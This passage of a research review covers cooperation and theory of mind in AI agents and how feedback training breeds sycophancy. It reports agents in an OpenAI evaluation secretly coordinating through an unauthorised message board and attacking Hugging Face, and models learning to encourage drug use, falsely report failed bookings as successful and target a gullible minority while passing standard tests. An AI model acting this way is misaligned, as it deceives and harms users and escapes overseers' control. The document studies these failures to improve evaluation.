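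The score does not show how much of Cicero's success came from negotiating and how much from choosing good moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. By the paper's standard, mastery includes keeping words and actions consistent, which Cicero's design makes difficult. Cicero based its messages on the move it intended to make that turn, which favours honesty. But it revised its plan after every message it sent or received, so a promise that matched the plan when Cicero made it could soon be out of date.

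### Language models as Hanabi partners

Language models are first trained on human text, so they may already share many human conventions. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in Hanabi. Each model played with copies of itself in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. Reasoning models generally scored above 13 points and other models below 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and more than 23 for the best specialised programs.

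When Ramesh and colleagues paired different language models, the team's score reliably fell between the scores the two models achieved with copies of themselves. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' agents trained by plain self-play scored about 24 with copies of themselves but 2.52 with unfamiliar partners. The agents trained with other-play and the extra task still did better than any of the language models, at 22.07, though their partners had learned by the same method. The language models may have played well together because they learned similar conventions from human writing. Or they may have used hardly any conventions and taken each hint literally, which would also make them easy to play with and might help explain why their best scores were lower. Ramesh and colleagues did not pair the models with people, so their results don't show whether a person would find these models good partners.

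The models also differed in how well they used information about what each player knew. One kind of prompt listed every colour and number that each card could still be, given the hints so far, and offered advice on strategy and calculating probabilities. This generally helped the reasoning models and lowered the scores of nearly all the others. Another prompt required a model to keep its own notes from turn to turn on what each player could have deduced. The strongest models could do this, though not reliably.

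Scores depend heavily on such details. SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark, reported 6 points for DeepSeek-R1 in the two-player game, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. Many of the models they tested, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of Hanabi games in which a language model had rated every possible move. The Qwen model's Hanabi score rose by up to 156%, to within 3 points of o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. It also improved by 11 percentage points on a different cooperative game, in which a group has to guess numbers together. This is better evidence of a transferable skill than SPIRAL's gains in mathematics because both games are cooperative, although following instructions more carefully could account for part of the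 improvement.

### Residents and visitors

With more than two players, an agent may have to fit in with a group's habits or protect its own group from a newcomer. Melting Pot is a set of tests for this, designed for reinforcement learning agents. Each test combines a "substrate", which is a small world with its rules, and a background population of bots that the agents have not met in training. The agents under test are the focal players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) defines their score as the average reward per focal player:

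*S* = (1/*N*) Σ *R*ᵢ

*N* is the number of focal players and *R*ᵢ is the reward focal player *i* receives. The bots' rewards don't count. In resident mode, focal players are the majority, and the test shows whether the way they behave as a group holds up when a few outsiders are present. In visitor mode, focal players are the minority, and the test is often whether they can recognize the bots' conventions and follow them.

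*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes both modes for a game about claiming territory. In resident mode, eight focal agents share a map with one bot that runs around claiming as much as it can. Their best response is often to zap it early with a beam, so that it can't disrupt whatever way of dividing the land they have developed. In visitor mode, one focal agent joins eight such bots. It would probably earn more by defending one area and zapping any bot that came close than by running around claiming land as the bots do.

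A high score therefore means that an agent did well for itself, or for its own group, among unfamiliar agents. Whether this requires cooperation depends on the environment and the bots, so a high score does not always show that the agent cooperates well.

### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest applied the same design to language models and chose situations in which an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results. The agents act by describing in words what they want to do, and a "game master" program decides what happens. There were five settings:

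- friends choosing a pub, when each has a favourite and some pubs may be closed
- merchants haggling over the price of fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike for higher wages
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma

Twenty-five teams entered, all using the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote the code around the model, which might store memories, do calculations or tell the model what to consider before acting. They could practise on public versions of the settings, but the organisers tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with different characters, times and places.

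The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a standard "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison, and most did about as well or worse. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during practice than in the test, which suggests that the teams had fitted their code to the public scenarios and that what the agents learned may not carry over to new ones.

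Before the contest, Smith and colleagues had labelled the settings with the abilities they seemed to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These estimates are weaker evidence about separate abilities than they seem, because eight labels share only five settings. Four of the five are labelled "persuasion" and the fifth is haggling, so agents would appear bad at persuasion if haggling were easier for any reason. "Coordination" applies only to the pubs and "following conventions" only to the reality show.

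Some failures were mostly unrelated to understanding others. Agents got distracted from their task or forgot their goals, and the language model sometimes produced irrelevant text. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these problems to the model, which was small even when they chose it. The average score is therefore poor evidence about the best models of 2026. The drop in score between practice and testing matters more, because developers can still tune an agent to familiar scenarios when it uses a stronger model.

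### Groups that nobody planned

Melting Pot and Concordia test groups that researchers assemble deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each in its own closed environment. The agents formed a group, which they should not have done, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings for 7 to 13 July.

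METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a page from an Argentine university, repeats these figures and adds that the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

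A test of one agent at a time could easily miss such behaviour, partly because rare events become common in large groups. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking some forbidden step by itself. In 100 separate tests, there is a 90% chance of never seeing it. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one takes the step is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If the agents really were isolated, only one or two would be likely to do it. If they can communicate, the others may copy the first one or build on what it found.

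Agents may also respond to how many others are taking part. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of starting by itself, and all the rest join once ten have started. In a group of 1,200, six would start on average, and the chance of reaching ten is roughly 8%. In a group of 2,400, that chance is about 76%. The agents are identical in the two groups, and one tested alone would usually do nothing.

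These numbers are invented, and METR's totals don't show how the real agents influenced one another or how many would have attacked alone. But they do show that a safety estimate for each agent can't simply be applied to a group of 1,200, especially if the estimate assumes that the agents cannot communicate. About 500 agents did not join, so even within this group, knowing what most agents did would not have been enough to predict what a given one would do.

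Melting Pot's two modes suggest better tests. Researchers could place one agent in a simulated group whose other members have started breaking a rule, and record whether it joins them, refuses or alerts someone. They could also run whole groups of different sizes, with and without a way to communicate, to measure how often any agent starts breaking the rule.

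## How language models treat real users

Most people who use a language model talk to it one-on-one, often to get advice, comfort or an opinion. Developers collect users' reactions and train later versions on them. This rewards a model for understanding people only well enough to predict what they will approve of.

### What approval rewards

Training on human feedback relies on a reward model, the network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made between answers A and B:

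*p*(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

As before, σ turns a number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and if people prefer A 60% of the time, its score should be about 0.41 higher.

The developer then tunes the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model π₀. The best policy has the same form as the one Cicero's planner used in Diplomacy:

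π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(*r*(answer)/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a user makes a factual mistake, and the model can either agree or correct it. The original model agrees 10% of the time, and raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, tuning amplifies this mild preference, and the model agrees about 86% of the time.

Training on approval also rewards a model for inferring what each user thinks. Suppose half of all users support a cap on rents and half oppose it. An answer that takes a side gets a thumbs-up from 80% of the users who already agree with it and 40% of the others, so a model that always takes the same side averages 60%. A model that correctly infers each user's view from the wording of the question, and agrees with it, gets 80%. Training would favour this model even over one whose balanced answers get 70% from everyone. Approval also rewards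 useful applications of the same skill, such as recognising that a user is a beginner and explaining more simply.

### How often models tell users what they want to hear

Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found, in comparisons Anthropic had collected, that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that tuning a model to score higher on a reward model sometimes made it less truthful.

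How much of the problem comes from feedback is still in dispute. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence as mostly observational, and notes that it often cannot separate the effect of a biased reward from that of the training procedure. Models could also pick up some agreeableness from human writing before they receive any feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), whose title disputes the usual explanation, therefore measures sycophancy at successive stages of training. It uses three kinds of test:

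- how often a model repeats an opinion that the user has expressed
- how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects
- how often it goes too far to protect the user's self-image

Language models can be easy to sway. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports a finding by Laban and colleagues that models changed 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks. In a 2025 study, some models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

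Some agreement with users is justified, so comparing models with people is more informative than measuring agreement alone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. For example, if people affirmed 40% of such actions, the models would affirm about 60%. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else.

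The exact rates depend on how researchers measure them. *FIGS* (2026) examined 40 answers that SycEval, a widely used test, had flagged as sycophantic, and judged 9 to be valid corrections. SycEval also missed 37 mild cases in which the answer was correct but came with flattery or unnecessary hedging. Another test, ELEPHANT, counts appropriate warmth as sycophancy, so a model could improve its score by being cold to a recently bereaved person. But warmth and accuracy may conflict. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* whose title says that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

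Most tests also use short, scripted objections, while a real user can keep arguing and respond to what the model just said. *SPINE* (2026) introduces conversations of up to 25 turns in which each new challenge depends on the model's last reply.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found it too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

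The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

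Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results. The user trial measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these measures, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

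OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when metrics are good, and to test some models with volunteers before release. Its account is good evidence that a reward from real users can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. It does not show how much the reward contributed, because OpenAI did not publish separate results for each change to the model.

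### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what such a reward might do in a worse case, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated Llama's replies. After each round, the researchers trained Llama to produce more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

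The conversations covered four situations: a user confided a wish to take drugs again, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, raised a political question, or asked for help with a booking. In the booking conversations, the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage drug use, play down risks, agree with extreme political views, and tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

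In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible. The susceptible users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The other users were independent and approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

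This meets Riemer and colleagues' behavioural definition of functional theory of mind, because the model chose the replies that each kind of user would reward. The model could have done this without representing anyone's beliefs, by learning to link certain words in the description with a certain kind of reply. The effect persisted when the descriptions marked susceptible users by something other than gullibility.

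The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training, up to 75% of the total. The harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the model did better on safety tests.
- **Filtering.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful before they could be used for training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked everywhere. In the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

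Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

The main weakness of this work is that all the users were simulated. The researchers told them what to reward, and admit that one of the four situations was unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn to find and exploit a susceptible minority of users, but not how large that minority is. Paid raters are harder to target individually than users, because the model usually has no information about them.

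The later GPT-4o update involved feedback from real users, but OpenAI did not report whether the model treated some of them differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a more direct remedy than filtering. It changes the training so that the model cannot agree with users' stated positions more than it did before tuning, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. This might prevent the political flattery, but it doesn't cover a lie about a booking, which doesn't involve agreeing with a stated position.

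### Do better theory-of-mind scores help users?

If a model can already infer what users think, making it better at belief questions could help it serve them or flatter them. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of raising the theory-of-mind scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Two were prompts, one telling the model to anticipate the user's needs and the other to consider the user's perspective. The other two were supervised fine-tuning on ExploreToM stories and, for Llama only, Lu and colleagues' reinforcement learning method.

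The nine tasks were conversations with simulated users, covering five school subjects, document editing, programming and two kinds of emotional support. None of the methods significantly improved results on the school subjects, document editing or programming. GPT-4o averaged 83.2% on the school subjects, and its best variant averaged 83.4%. Fine-tuning on stories lowered Llama's physics score by 6.6 points.

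The methods did better at emotional support. Both prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating on one set of counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58. But the prompt about anticipating needs also asked for a supportive tone, so its higher empathy ratings are weak evidence of better inference about users. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct, by up to 0.40 points.

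Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a higher test score without a matching benefit. It raised Llama's accuracy on first-person versions of the ToMi stories from 60.5% to 80.6%, but Llama's average counselling ratings were almost unchanged on one set and slightly lower on the other. The perspective prompt lowered the ToMi score to 58.0% but gave Llama its best counselling ratings. This mismatch is less surprising because simple rules can answer most ToMi questions without tracking beliefs.

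Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to choose a personal problem, such as a crisis at work, and discuss it for three rounds. In each round, participants ranked unlabelled replies from the original model and its variants, and the conversation continued from their favourite. They ranked GPT-4o with the anticipation prompt first 29.1% of the time and the original GPT-4o first 21.9% of the time (chance would give 25%). Overall, the rankings did not differ significantly between versions of GPT-4o (*p* = 0.52) or of Llama (*p* = 0.94).

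With about 50 people per model, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The gains on the original belief tests were also often small. GPT-4o improved by only 2 to 3 points on first-person Hi-ToM stories, so there was little improvement to carry over to real users. A correct answer to a physics question also depends much more on physics than on what the user believes. The study gives good reason not to assume that these methods help users, but it cannot rule out that a much larger gain in social reasoning would.

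### Persuading more than experts do

Persuasion seems to depend heavily on understanding the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared language models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. The table shows how much more their agreement rose after these chats than after chats about something unrelated.

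| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. They were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their own earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

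In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was just over three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

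The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### More arguments or a better model of the listener?

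The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

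A model can make up for not knowing the listener by making many claims. If each claim had a 5% chance of mattering to a particular person, at least one would matter 46% of the time with 12 claims and 85% of the time with 37. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but their data cannot distinguish it from other explanations, such as people taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

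The experiments did not vary how much the AI knew about the listener, so they do not measure the effect of personalisation. Shorter, slower messages also made people feel less understood, although that rating fell only about half as much as their ratings of the arguments. Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the rest. The evidence therefore suggests that the AI was more persuasive than humans mainly because of the information it supplied.

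*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a persuader's knowledge of its listener. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. It would choose the persuader's preferred proposal if it learned two particular facts, but a different one if it learned all four, so the persuader has to choose which facts to reveal. The persuader is sometimes shown what the target knows and values, and otherwise has to find out.

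These are the success rates of OpenAI's o3 and of human persuaders in persuading three successive targets: a program that ignored rhetoric, a person playing an assigned role, and a person with their own values.

| Target | o3, states hidden | People, states hidden | o3, states shown | People, states shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person in a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
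| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 used information about the target well when it already had it, but did no better than chance when it had to obtain that information. It did ask questions (4.7 per game, compared with 6.1 for people), but it also disclosed more facts (5.3, compared with 2.5). This often made it fail, because an extra fact could lead the program to choose the wrong proposal. With real people whose views were hidden, o3 asked almost no questions and still succeeded about half the time. Those people tolerated extra facts, and in the role-playing games they sometimes volunteered what they wanted.

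o3 did not need to find out a person's beliefs to persuade them. Knowing those beliefs may have helped, since its success with people's own values rose from 43% to 94%, but the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games. They acknowledge that poor planning or an unusually unhelpful target could explain o3's failure against the program. GPT-5 later did better than people at planning other characters' false beliefs in Slater and colleagues' task, so newer models may do better here too.

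### From a test score to conduct with users

A high score on belief questions is evidence that a model will often recognise what a user has misunderstood, at least in conversations that resemble the test, but it doesn't show how the model will respond. If a user wrongly believes that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, a model needs the same inference to correct the belief as to reassure the user that it is right. A low score is more useful as a warning, because a model that cannot tell what someone has misunderstood is unlikely to explain it well.

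A sycophancy test is closer to measuring the conduct that matters, but a model can score well on it and still have a problem that affects few users. If a model mistreats 2% of people, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. Developers could instead run matched conversations that differ only in the user's apparent opinion, expertise or dependence on the model. If the model's factual claims change with the user's opinion, it is adapting them to the user. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, where any cues the model has learned to respond to are most likely to appear.

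Tests of objections should include good ones. A simple measure is

*D* = *p*(changes answer | good reason) − *p*(changes answer | bad reason)

A model's *D* is 0.8 if it accepts 90% of good objections and 10% of bad ones, and zero if it accepts all objections or none. Measuring *D* early and late in long conversations, with memory on and off, would show whether it falls as the model learns more about the user.

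Developers also need measures of success that do not depend on users' approval. A program can check whether a booking exists, and an independent reader can check the claims in an answer. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for these checks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, people's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. For advice about work or relationships, developers could ask people again weeks later, which would at least show whether they still thought the advice was good. OpenAI's planned trials with volunteers could collect such answers before a release. But volunteers who like being agreed with may not report it as a fault, so the trials would also need the matched conversations.
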